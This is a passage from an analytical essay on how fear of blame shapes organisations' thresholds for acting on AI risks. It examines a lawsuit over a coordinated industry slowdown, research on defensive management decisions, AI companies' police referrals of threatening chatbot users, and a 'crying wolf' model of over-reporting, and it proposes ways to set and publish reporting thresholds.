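Finally, some harms are too large for any penalty to match. Penalties stop growing once a company is bankrupt or an executive has lost his job. If the harm from the executive's model rose from 100 to 1,000,000, the harm threshold would fall to about one in a million, but his blame threshold would stay at 33% because his whole career was already at stake. Economists call someone who cannot pay for the harm they cause "judgement-proof". In the most extreme AI scenarios, there might be no court or regulator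 left to hold anyone responsible. In practice, this limit doesn't affect the blame for a false alarm, because investors or a board can impose a penalty that matches the cost of an unnecessary delay. So the larger the possible disaster, the further an organisation driven by blame alone will fall short of doing enough.

### A lawsuit over slowing down

AI companies were recently sued over caution. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development for safety, and the leaders of the other three companies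 had publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. The plaintiffs call this an illegal agreement among competitors and say that slower progress reduces the value of their subscriptions.

The harm from an unnecessary slowdown would usually be hard to see, because each subscriber would get a slightly worse product than they might have had, and almost none would notice or complain. A class action gives this false alarm a forum, in the map's terms, by combining the small losses into one claim before a court that can order the companies to pay.

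The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, but a company that does so may fall behind. The complaint cites a July 2026 statement in which senior staff at several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Companies that slow down together may be sued. The plaintiffs say they would accept a request to the government for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Amodei had already asked for a narrow waiver covering safety discussions, but President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

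The suit is limited evidence. No court had ruled on its allegations when Huamani wrote, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that his company did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also says that private agreements between companies are a dangerous way to control AI, so he is not simply accusing the companies of being too careful.

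Even so, the case shows a weakness in the blame sum. The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay, long before anyone could know whether a slowdown was necessary. If acting brings blame whether or not the threat is real, the expected blame for acting is B_f rather than (1 − p) × B_f, and the threshold rises to B_f / B_m. For the executive with the untested model, the threshold is 5 / 10, or 50% instead of 33%. Successful caution often has this problem, because when the disaster does not happen, the people who made sacrifices for it cannot tell that the caution worked.

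### How often people decide defensively

Blame thresholds matter only if people choose options they think are worse for their organisation. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) provide the most detailed evidence in *C. Y. A* ("cover your ass"), a survey of 950 managers in a large German public administration, from the most senior down to the lowest level that supervised staff. They defined a defensive decision for the managers and asked how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component.

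On average, the managers reported that 2.5 out of ten decisions were defensive. About 80% reported at least one, and 17% said that at least half were defensive. Defensive decisions were common at every level of the hierarchy.

The researchers also measured how each manager's team dealt with failure, using eight statements, including one about whether the first response to an error was to look for the person responsible. Managers whose teams treated failure more constructively reported fewer defensive decisions, with a correlation of −0.31 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none). Managers who spoke up more to their own superiors also reported fewer, but the correlation was weaker, at −0.15. All the factors in the researchers' statistical model, including job satisfaction and seniority, explained only about 13% of the differences between managers.

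Politics made less difference than Weaver's theory might suggest. About a third of the managers said that elected local politicians directly influenced their work, but these managers did not report more defensive decisions than the others. Yet 14% of the answers about what causes defensive decisions mentioned politics. The researchers suspect that some managers were using politicians as scapegoats.

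When managers gave examples of their own, the most common motive was avoiding conflict, at 35%, followed by giving in to pressure from superiors, at 19%. One manager kept a senior colleague in the team despite expecting serious damage to its services, and parts of the service stalled for 16 months. Another gave a job to an internal candidate instead of a better outside one because superiors wanted it. Legal consequences rarely came up, and the people whose reactions mattered to these managers were usually inside the organisation.

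### Defensive does not always mean cautious

Many of the German managers' examples involve leaving things as they were, whereas doctors err by doing too much. Artinger and colleagues cite research in which 93% of American doctors reported practising defensive medicine, such as ordering scans or performing surgery that patients did not need. The thresholds may explain this, because a patient can sue over a missed tumour but will probably never learn that a scan was unnecessary.

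A defensive decision can also mean taking too much risk. Artinger and colleagues give the example of investment managers before the 2008 financial crisis, who might buy an investment they believed was overvalued because everyone else was buying it. If the price collapsed, they would lose money alongside everyone else, but if they stayed out and the price kept rising, they would have to explain why they had missed the gains. A company that distrusts an AI system but deploys it because its competitors have deployed theirs is in a similar position.

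The survey shows that defensive decisions are common in one large organisation, but the 2.5 figure doesn't show whether that organisation does too much or too little. The researchers think the figure is conservative, since people tend to under-report behaviour that looks bad. But they began their question by telling managers that such decisions are frequent, which may have pushed the answers up. Some of the examples, such as staying with a poor IT supplier out of inertia, had little to do with self-protection, so managers may have counted ordinary bad decisions as defensive.

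The sample is also uncertain because managers passed the invitation down the hierarchy by email, and the researchers could only estimate that between 1,500 and 2,700 people received it. Superiors who feared what their staff might report could have withheld it. Because each manager described both the team and their own decisions, a gloomy mood could have affected both answers and produced part of the correlation. The article's text also contradicts its regression table on the effects of age and experience, so neither finding is usable.

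*Defensive Administration*, by Battini and Decarolis, examines officials who do nothing, or choose a less useful option, because they fear personal losses. To avoid relying on what officials say about themselves, Battini and Decarolis studied the liability insurance that Italian officials can buy, and compared the timing of public works tenders with how actively the country's Court of Auditors intervened. This approach can detect behaviour that a survey would miss, although officials may also delay a tender because an active auditor has made them prepare it more carefully.

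### An experiment with 315 managers

Artinger and colleagues said that it would take an experiment to settle what causes defensive decisions, and some of them later helped run one. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave workplace scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. They varied psychological safety (the belief that people can take risks and admit mistakes without punishment) and authentic leadership (the leader is honest, fair and consistent).

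Managers chose defensively more often when they lacked both psychological safety and an authentic leader. An authentic leader made up for a lack of psychological safety, but made no further difference where people already felt safe. *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (Tran, Nandula and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the experiment, reports that about 18% chose defensively when they lacked both, compared with 12% when they lacked only safety. The difference is modest, and the decisions were imagined, with nobody's job at risk.

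The managers also estimated that 20% of their own most important decisions in the past year had been defensive, compared with 34% of their colleagues'. Some may have been too embarrassed to admit how often they protected themselves, or may have mistaken colleagues' sincere disagreement for defensiveness. The researchers used a new tool to estimate that defensive decisions cost the organisation opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue. They call this a first estimate, and it is too uncertain to use in a budget because it relies on managers' guesses about the value of choices nobody made.

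Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues (2021) found in *Defensive Decision Making*, a study with two rounds of questions, that job insecurity made defensive decisions more likely and psychological safety made them less likely. This fits Weaver's argument that people put avoiding blame first when their position is at risk. The finding also suggests that an organisation that adopts AI while cutting staff should expect more defensive decisions about AI from its remaining managers.

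### Other reasons for doing too much or too little

Overconfidence can also make an organisation miss the harm threshold, even when blame plays no part. In *Policy overreaction*, Maor (2012) started from the well-established finding that many people trust their intuitions too much, and argued that this leads governments to overreact. An overconfident manager applies a sensible threshold to a bad estimate of p. For example, she is 60% sure that the tool is faulty after reading about eleven patients. She can also underreact if she is too sure that her own hospital's version is fine.

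People can also be right about the probability and wrong about the harm. According to Meyer, the World Health Organization correctly judged how far the virus would spread in the 2009 swine flu pandemic but did not recognise and communicate early enough that it was no more deadly than ordinary flu, and many countries overreacted as a result. From six pilot cases, Meyer hypothesises that three things can cause errors in either direction: drawing the wrong lessons from earlier incidents, dividing decisions among units that each watch for only one kind of threat, and having strong preferences before the evidence arrives. The effect of specialised units is easy to mistake for blame avoidance, because a team that looks only for AI failures will tend to ignore the harm done by switching systems off, even if nobody on it fears blame.

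Someone may also respond disproportionately on purpose because they expect it to work. Maor, in *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis*, gives the example of central banks in the 2007–2008 financial crisis, which lent freely to stop a panic. In the United States, Congress set aside $700 billion for the banking crisis and reduced this to $475 billion once the situation had stabilised. In 2012, Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. An unlimited promise can calm investors in a way that a measured one cannot, and the bank may then never have to spend the money.

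It is debatable whether these responses were overreactions. If a commitment stops the panic because it is large, its benefits may well exceed its costs, and it looks excessive only to someone who ignores its effect on confidence. Many of Maor's successful cases are therefore probably better described as large responses than as overreactions. The distinction still matters for judging AI decisions, because a hospital might withdraw all of a supplier's products over one fault to get a quick answer, and an outsider could easily mistake that for panic.

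Deliberate responses are not always in the public interest. In *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, Maor (2019) argues that politicians sometimes overreact on purpose to please voters or look tough, and underreact on purpose to avoid blame, which may lead them to overreact deliberately later. The thresholds give one reason for that sequence. A politician who has ignored a danger may face little blame until an incident occurs, when B_m suddenly rises and the blame threshold drops below the harm threshold. In *Rethinking disproportionate policy making by introducing proportionate politics*, Daugbjerg and McConnell object that work like Maor's still gives too little attention to politics. A response out of proportion to a problem may be in proportion to the political trouble the problem causes.

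The remaining explanation is honest disagreement. The executive's harm threshold is about 1%. If one colleague puts the chance that the model hides its mistakes at 0.5% and another puts it at 5%, they should make opposite decisions, even though neither is protecting himself. The larger the possible harm, the lower the threshold, so decisions about the worst dangers of AI depend on small differences between small probabilities, which people have the least evidence to estimate. Someone who puts the chance at 20% will find it hard to believe that the executive released the model in good faith.

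### Asking which option the decision-maker privately preferred

All these explanations can produce the same decision, so we can't tell them apart from the decision alone. It helps to ask whether the decision-maker privately thought another option was better for the organisation. If so, the decision was defensive or served some other personal aim, such as winning credit with voters. If not, the decision-maker may have been overconfident, chosen a drastic response for its effect, or disagreed with the critic about the risk.

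If the hospital manager writes in her notebook on Thursday, "Probably nothing, and the queue will be dreadful, but I'm switching it off," her decision is defensive. If she writes that the tool is probably faulty, she may be wrong about the evidence, but she is not putting herself first. If she writes that switching it off is the only way to make the supplier respond by morning, she has deliberately chosen a drastic measure, and the next question is whether it was likely to work.

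Maor recommends using first-hand knowledge and eyewitness accounts to establish that policymakers chose a disproportionate response by design. The evidence should show that they saw it as disproportionate, set it at a level very likely to make it so, and thought it through and debated it. An organisation has an easier option because it can ask the people involved before it acts. They can rank the options anonymously, then say what they would choose if somebody else had to answer for the result. If the anonymous ranking differs from the official recommendation, blame avoidance is a likely reason. Early drafts of the recommendation can also help, especially if the preferred option changed after a lawyer or press officer read one.

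This test will miss some defensive decisions because people can persuade themselves that the safe choice for them is also the right one. The executive who wants to release the model may sincerely come to believe that the tester is unreliable, and then rank the release first even in an anonymous survey. One way to check is to ask people with similar expertise who will face no blame for either error to estimate the probability. If they put it at 10% and everyone whose bonus depends on the release puts it below 1%, the disagreement probably did not arise from the evidence, even if it is sincere.

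## Setting the threshold for raising an alarm

The hospital manager can switch off her triage tool, and the executive can delay his model, but often the person who sees a danger can only warn somebody else. If a user tells a chatbot that he wants to kill people, the company that runs it can close his account, but only the police can intervene in person, and they may not know about the threat unless the company reports it.

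The harm threshold is still the probability of danger above which a report does less harm than silence. But the formula applies to each decision separately, and the police have limited time. A weak report does some harm to the person it names, and it also takes an officer away from a stronger report. The best threshold therefore depends partly on how many other reports the company is sending.

### The account OpenAI did not report

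In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI detected an account that broke the company's rules. Staff reviewed it to decide whether to ban the user and whether to tell the police, and chose only the ban. OpenAI's vice president of global policy later wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

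On 10 February 2026, the user, who was 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five children aged 12 and 13 at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a blog post relaying Guardian reporting, gives this summary of the police account. When the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account after the ban, although it had a system for catching banned users who return.

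O'Leary sent her letter on 26 February, two days after Canadian ministers had questioned the company. She wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because someone may be about to commit violence without having discussed the target, means and timing with a chatbot. Under the new criteria, she said, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June.

The dates only partly support reading the letter as a company lowering its threshold after a disaster. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", which was probably before the shooting. Fear of blame may still have played a part, since a company can foresee this kind of case. In response to the shooting, OpenAI also committed to strengthening the criteria further with the Canadian government and outside experts. It also promised a direct contact for the Canadian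 police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the thresholds in its automated systems.

The assurance that OpenAI would now report this account is weak evidence that the new criteria are better, because anyone can write a rule that catches a case they already know about. Better evidence would include how many other accounts OpenAI would have reported to the police under the new criteria over the same period, and how many of those users went on to hurt nobody. O'Leary gave neither figure.

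In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported. A few days later, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described the company's procedure. Automated tools flag an account, and trained reviewers read the conversation in context, including what the user wrote before and after. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria and, for difficult cases, advice from mental health and behavioural experts. If the investigators find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI tells the police.

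The earlier version required credible and imminent planning, while the later one requires a credible and imminent risk. A reviewer can find a risk in a conversation that contains no plan, so this small change in wording could lead reviewers to refer many more people to the police.

### What British Columbia alleges

On 21 September 2026, the province of British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco. It mainly alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about the account and that the company's leaders refused. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint includes Altman among those leaders and relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the complaint's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented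 the tragedy". No court has tested these allegations.

OpenAI declined an interview with Weichel and sent a short statement expressing sympathy and a commitment to work with governments. It neither admitted nor denied that leaders had overruled the reviewers. The company's fullest answer is still O'Leary's letter, in which she claimed that the account fell below the threshold. Both versions can be true, because a reviewer may recommend a referral and a senior colleague may honestly judge that the case does not meet the rule. It is also possible that the leaders were thinking of the company's interests. The conversations themselves would help settle how borderline the case was, but the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says that OpenAI has refused to hand them over.

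Victims and their families had already sued in California. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of their claims, arguing that the claims belong in British Columbia because the shooting involves the province's police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. This argument is about where to hold a trial, but it also draws attention to other bodies that might share the blame.

OpenAI is known to have seen the account, had people review it, banned it and told nobody outside the company. It is alleged, but not established, that its leaders overruled their staff. It is even harder to know whether calling the police would have prevented the shooting, because they would have received the call about eight months before the attack and would have had to decide what to do about a teenager's conversations with a chatbot.

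### The case for a high bar

OpenAI defends a high threshold on privacy grounds. O'Leary mentions the hundreds of millions of people who use its products, nearly all of them harmlessly. Many write about violence because they are asking about the news, writing crime fiction, studying history or just angry, and the company argues that automated tools can fail to distinguish them from people who pose a real threat.

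An unnecessary report can also do serious harm. Officers may arrive armed, as they did at Kenwood High School over a bag of crisps. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that police in Brazil arrested a farmer after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. He was accused of discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that investigators received his messages without the chatbot's replies, which could make a conversation look quite different. The accusation is serious and he may be guilty, but a low threshold would put more people through this on weaker evidence.

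Futurism raised another objection when OpenAI first described its policy, which then referred to an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Someone could impersonate an enemy, type threats into a chatbot and have the police sent to the enemy's house, a form of harassment known as swatting. A lower threshold for reporting would make this easier.

A low threshold for alerting the police may also make people less safe. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to calm people down and direct them to crisis services. If people with violent thoughts expect a visit from the police, some will stop writing about those thoughts, and neither the chatbot nor the reviewers will be able to respond. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is.

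People wrongly reported have little recourse. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban, but its policy describes no way to challenge a referral, and a user may not know about a referral until the police arrive. By contrast, the victims of a missed threat have a provincial government suing on their behalf. This is the same imbalance as in the hospital, and it should lower the company's blame threshold.

The argument for a lower threshold is that a stricter one can require evidence that chats rarely contain. Someone planning an attack has no particular reason to tell a chatbot the date. If reviewers wait for a target, a weapon and a time, they will miss most of the real cases, perhaps including this one. Organisations therefore have a good reason to relax the rule as well as a wish to avoid blame, and which better describes the change depends on how many more harmless people are flagged.

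### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic reported at least three users between August and November 2026. Brinsa (2026) describes the first case in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, drawing on the San Francisco Standard, a local news site that obtained the police report. On a Friday afternoon in August, a user told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and notified the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday morning. The man told the Standard that he had been joking. The police had not arrested or charged him when the Standard published its article on 4 September.

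On 26 September, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and the next day that she had a new gun. According to *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on the arrest report, Anthropic's monitoring picked up the messages, a team of people reviewed them because they were so severe and reported them, and deputies arrested her at home. She faces a felony charge, and later said that she uses AI like a "diary". According to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026), the Florida law covers threats made in a manner in which another person may view them, so her defence may well argue that it doesn't cover a conversation with a machine.

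The third user was a man in his forties in Namyangju, near Seoul, who threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters because Claude's answers annoyed him. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) cites South Korean media reports that Anthropic gave his message and details to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. Kim (2026), in a Korean-language report for iNews24, dates the message to 24 November and the police visit to 2 December, when a tactical unit stood by outside. The police found no explosives and closed the case.

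The Korean case looks like a false alarm, since there was no real danger. Reporting him may still have been reasonable, because a reviewer in California could not tell whether a stranger who wrote about shipping explosives was serious. The other two cases are harder to classify. A man who tells the police or a journalist that he was joking would say so even if he had been serious. The felony charge shows that prosecutors think the woman's threat was illegal, but it doesn't show whether she would have carried it out.

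Two of the three threats were against Anthropic itself. If it had ignored one and an attack had followed, its own staff would have been the victims, and the company would have had to explain why it did nothing. The harm from a needless report falls on the user. Anthropic's threshold could plausibly be lower for threats against its own offices than for threats against a school in another country. That would not necessarily be wrong, since the company knows more about its own building. Brinsa adds that, days after the August messages, security guards in Anthropic's lobby stopped a man who said an executive would be killed.

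Speed also matters. In San Francisco, nearly four days, including a weekend, passed between the message and the call to the police. That is a long time to wait if a threat is imminent enough to justify handing over somebody's private conversation. The Korean case took eight days, but Kim reports that Anthropic passed the message on immediately, so most of the delay probably came later.

Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic applied a consistent rule. Constantin quotes its privacy policy, which allows it to share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. Brinsa objects that Anthropic does not publish who decides, how quickly, what threshold they use, or what happens to conversations that fall below it. A spokesperson told the Standard that the August referral was the company's "safeguards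 process working as intended", but that is hard to assess without knowing how the process is meant to work.

### Why more alarms can carry less information

Banks have faced the same decision for decades, because governments require them to report customers they suspect of laundering money. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, a 2011 article by the economist Előd Takáts, analyses what happens when a government punishes banks for failing to report. The title refers to the fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours stop coming when he calls.

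In the model, a bank, unlike the government, can observe its customers. The bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it an imperfect indication of whether the transaction is money laundering. It then decides whether to report the transaction, and the government uses the reports to choose what to investigate. If the government later discovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. The government cannot verify how suspicious the transaction looked to the bank at the time, so it also fines banks that had little reason for suspicion.

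A simplified version of the bank's sum shows the effect. Suppose that filing a report costs the bank c, the expected fine for an unreported case of laundering is F, and the bank thinks the probability of laundering is p. Silence costs it p × F on average, and a report costs it c. The bank reports when

p > c / F

If filing a report costs a bank $100 and the expected fine for not reporting laundering is $1,000, the bank reports transactions that are more than 10% likely to be laundering. If the government raises the expected fine to $100,000, the bank reports anything above 0.1%. It then files many more reports, but the added ones cover less suspicious transactions, so the average report is weaker evidence that the customer is a criminal.

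If the fine is high enough, c / F falls below the probability of crime for even the most ordinary payment, and the bank reports everything. It then has no reason to pay for monitoring, because the results would not change what it reports. The government receives a list of all the bank's customers and learns nothing from it. With no fine, the bank files no reports, and the government again learns nothing. The useful range lies between these extremes, and a government that keeps raising fines because it cares about the crime can set them too high for the reports to be informative.

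Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. A fee f raises the bank's threshold to (c + f) / F, so the bank stops reporting its weakest suspicions. Few politicians would want to charge a company for warning the police about a possible shooting, but anything that makes the company bear some of the harm from a false alarm has a similar effect. For example, the company could be required to publish how many of its reports led nowhere.

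For an AI company, the lawsuit takes the place of the fine. British Columbia is seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Unlike the government in the model, a court can obtain the conversations and consider how suspicious they looked in June 2025. But the more hindsight makes them look like a clearer warning than they were, the closer the company comes to the bank's position, where the safest rule is to report almost everything.

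### Twenty referrals or three hundred

An invented example shows how much the threshold can matter. Suppose a company's automated system flags 1,000 accounts in a month, and 10 belong to people who will attack somebody unless the police intervene. Under a strict rule, the company refers 20 accounts, including 6 of the dangerous ones. Under a loose rule, it refers 300, including 9 of the dangerous ones. The police have time to examine 50 accounts, and they cannot tell from the referrals which are the most serious.

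| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred | 20 | 300 |
| Dangerous people referred | 6 | 9 |
| Dangerous people not referred | 4 | 1 |
| Harmless people referred | 14 | 291 |
| Accounts the police examine | 20 | 50 |
| Dangerous people the police find, on average | 6 | 1.5 |
| Harmless people the police examine, on average | 14 | 48.5 |

Under the strict rule, the police examine every referral and find all 6 dangerous people among them. Under the loose rule, they examine only 50 of the 300 referrals, so on average they find one sixth of the 9 dangerous people, or 1.5. The company therefore flags more dangerous people under the loose rule, but the police find fewer. They also investigate more than three times as many harmless people.

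A company worried about the next lawsuit would still choose the loose rule, even though an average of 8.5 attackers go unstopped under it, compared with 4 under the strict rule. The strict rule leaves 4 dangerous people the company knew about and did not report, and the loose rule leaves 1. If one of the other dangerous people attacks somebody after a loose referral, the company can show that it told the police, who never opened the file. It could therefore expect blame for only one of the 8.5, and anyone who looked only at the company's own record would think the loose rule was the more responsible choice.

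Two changes would reverse the result. The first is giving the police time to examine more accounts. Under the loose rule, they find 3 dangerous people for every 100 accounts they examine, so they find as many as under the strict rule if they can examine 200 accounts, and more if they can examine over 200. If they could examine all 300, they would find 9.

A loose rule does little damage to detection if the company also ranks its referrals. Suppose it refers 300 accounts but marks the 20 that would have met the strict rule. The police examine those first and find 6 dangerous people. They use their remaining 30 places on the other 280 accounts, which contain 3 more, and find about 0.3 of them on average. The total of 6.3 is slightly better than under the strict rule, though the police examine 30 more people to reach it. It is doubtful that the ranking would stay useful, because a company that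 fears blame for missing a threat also fears blame for having marked one "low priority", and may mark nearly everything urgent.

The numbers were chosen to make the point clear, and with less extreme ones the loose rule might be better. But the example shows that choosing between the rules requires knowing the recipient's capacity as well as the company's error rates.

### What happened when banks came under pressure

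Takáts tested his model against American data. Reports of suspicious transactions rose quickly as penalties became harsher, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. The model predicts this, but prosecutions may have fallen for other reasons, such as prosecutors turning to terrorism after 2001. Two national trends are not enough to separate these explanations.

Evidence from Italy is a closer test because researchers could compare individual banks. A 2019 Bank of Italy paper by Gara, Manaresi and colleagues found that banks reported more suspicious transactions after the authorities inspected their controls against money laundering. Good reports increased too, whereas one would expect only poor reports to increase if the banks had simply been protecting themselves.

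This counts against the assumption that pressure always produces noise. It is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts better reporting when a bank has been doing too little and the pressure is moderate. Inspectors can also look through the cases a bank decided not to report and ask why, which may explain the result. This gives the bank a reason to record its judgement carefully, while a fine for every missed case encourages it to report without judging which cases merit it.

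*How to Dodge Drowning in Data?* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) compares what happened when governments replaced fixed reporting rules, such as reporting every transaction above a certain sum, with rules that asked banks to judge the risk themselves. The change was meant to reduce the number of reports, but in most countries the number rose and the quality fell, because banks feared penalties for a wrong judgement. In the Netherlands, banks filed fewer and better reports.

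Unger and van Waarden attribute the difference to how regulators and banks dealt with each other. In the United States they approached the rules as adversaries, while Dutch supervisors negotiated with the banks until they shared an understanding of what was worth reporting. A comparison between a few countries cannot rule out other causes, and negotiation may be easier in a small country with a few large banks. Still, the Dutch case suggests that the same rule can produce good or bad reports depending on whether the sender knows what the recipient wants.

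The evidence suggests that pressure to report can improve reporting when individual judgements are also scrutinised. It also suggests that pressure is most likely to flood the recipient with reports when a company faces heavy penalties for failing to report, faces none for false alarms, and has not agreed with the recipient on what to report.

### What the published counts can tell us

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo points out that it gave nothing to compare the number with. The announcement did not include figures for earlier quarters, a breakdown by country or type of threat, the number of arrests, or the number of conversations the referrals came from.

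The company also said that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about the Brazilian farmer. He left custody on 13 August after 54 days, which would put his arrest around 20 June and OpenAI's report of him before the third quarter began. Two cases would be weak support for a claim covering 200 referrals, and one of the two is apparently not among the 200.

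Two hundred referrals in a quarter is slightly more than two a day, spread over many countries. That seems too few to overwhelm the police, so there is no sign yet that OpenAI is crying wolf in Takáts's sense. There could still be a problem in one place, and the total could grow quickly if the lawsuits succeed. The small number also doesn't show that the referrals are good ones.

Another of OpenAI's counts is much larger. The company sends reports of child sexual abuse material and child endangerment to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit that reviews them and passes them to the police. OpenAI counted 75,027 such reports in the first half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026, an increase of 69%.

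American law requires online companies to report this material when they become aware of it, so OpenAI has much less choice than it has with threats of violence. ChatGPT has also grown, and more users would produce more reports under the same rule. The counts overlap because OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or image, and it sends supplements when it learns more about a serious case. The increase in reports therefore does not show that OpenAI lowered its threshold out of fear. To tell whether it now sends too many unhelpful reports, one would need to know whether the share that investigators can use has fallen, and OpenAI's figures do not cover that.

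OpenAI's child-safety reports go to a body whose job is to receive and sort them, and the company publishes the count for each half-year. No equivalent body handles the reports about violence in these cases. The FBI forwarded the Brazilian and Korean reports, and elsewhere OpenAI has contacted local police, who may never have received a referral from an AI company.

### Choosing and reviewing the threshold

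A company should begin by estimating how often its rule misses dangerous people and how often it reports harmless ones. To do that, it has to define "dangerous" in advance, or reviewers will decide case by case to suit the result. The Korean man made a threat but had no explosives. He was a correct referral if the company counts anyone who makes a threat as dangerous, but a false alarm if it counts only people who would have attacked.

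False alarms are easier to measure than missed threats, because the company can ask the police what they found. The answer may be ambiguous, since a police visit may itself stop an attack and make a real threat look like a false alarm. To look for missed threats, the company can check whether people later charged with violence had accounts it banned. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge user's second account in much this way, after the police had named her. A company can also give a random sample of unreported cases to outside experts who do not know what it decided.

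Small samples will give misleading estimates of how many dangerous people a rule misses. In the invented example, 980 accounts go unreported under the strict rule. If experts examined 100 of them and found nobody dangerous, the true rate could still be about 3%, or 29 dangerous people among the 980 rather than the example's 4. A company that can examine only a small sample should publish the range of possible rates and avoid claiming that it misses nobody.

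Next, the company should ask the police how many referrals they can examine and what makes one useful. The Dutch experience is most relevant here. O'Leary's promise of a direct contact with the Canadian police is a start, but she presented it as a way to send information faster. The company could also use that contact to agree on the number, format and ranking of referrals, and to learn afterwards which ones wasted police time. If the police can handle 50 a month, the company should rank its cases and send the strongest. If it regularly has more than 50 serious cases, that is an argument for more police staff. The company should report an immediate and specific threat at once, even if it has already reached the monthly limit.

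Police capacity should not be the only limit on referrals. A well-staffed force might accept 300 referrals, but the 291 harmless people would still have a claim not to be referred. The company has to decide how much weight to give the harm of a needless visit before it asks how many referrals the police can handle, and people from outside the company and the police should have a say in that decision.

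The company should then publish the threshold, with the number of accounts it reviewed, the number it referred and its estimates of both errors. It should keep its detection methods secret, but publishing the general standard would do little to help dangerous users stay below the threshold. OpenAI already tells the public that a user need not mention a target, means or timing, and it is hard to see how that helps anyone to plan an attack. Publishing a figure, such as "we refer cases that our reviewers think are at least 5% likely to lead to serious violence", would reveal no more, and it would let critics argue about the 5% before anyone had died.

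Publishing both counts would also expose the company to blame for reporting harmless people. Almost nobody outside the company can now see how many it has reported, so it has little to lose by reporting more. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with a report on the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to particular figures, and that its promise to share "meaningful findings" leaves it to decide what is meaningful. It will probably be most tempted to leave out the number of referrals that led nowhere.

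Finally, the company should set the date of the next review in advance. Pressure to lower the threshold is strongest in the weeks after an attack, when it is easier to picture the person the old rule missed than the people a new one would wrongly report. Some changes cannot wait, such as repairing a system that failed to recognise a banned user. The company can also change the threshold temporarily before the review. At the review, it should apply the old and new rules to the same past accounts and compare how many dangerous and how many harmless people would have been reported to the police under each. The temporary change should lapse that day unless the comparison justifies keeping it.

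## Telling a measure that works from one that is only seen

Once the evidence passes an organisation's threshold for acting, blame also affects what the organisation chooses to do. A visible measure is a safeguard that outsiders can see the organisation has adopted, whether or not it reduces harm. Many visible measures do reduce harm, but an organisation can be better off adopting one that doesn't, even if everyone there knows it doesn't work.

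### How a useless measure wins

Suppose a company's AI system has a 5% chance of causing serious harm this year, and the blame would cost the company 100. The company can spend 1 on a visible measure, such as an online course on responsible AI for all its staff. The course leaves the chance of harm at 5%, but critics are gentler with a company that had taken precautions, so the cost of blame falls to 40. Or the company can spend 3 on an effective measure, such as weekly testing by engineers, which cuts the chance of harm to 1%. Nobody outside the company notices the testing, so the cost of blame stays at 100.

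| Company buys | Price | Chance of harm | Blame if it happens | Expected blame | Total cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 5% | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Visible measure | 1 | 5% | 40 | 2 | 3 |
| Effective measure | 3 | 1% | 100 | 1 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 1% | 40 | 0.4 | 4.4 |

The company buys the course, and the danger stays at 5%.

Without the course, the testing would have been worth buying, since it costs 3 and reduces expected blame by 4. Once the company has the course, the testing reduces expected blame by only 1.6, which is less than its cost. The course therefore wastes 1 and also removes the company's reason to buy the safeguard that works.

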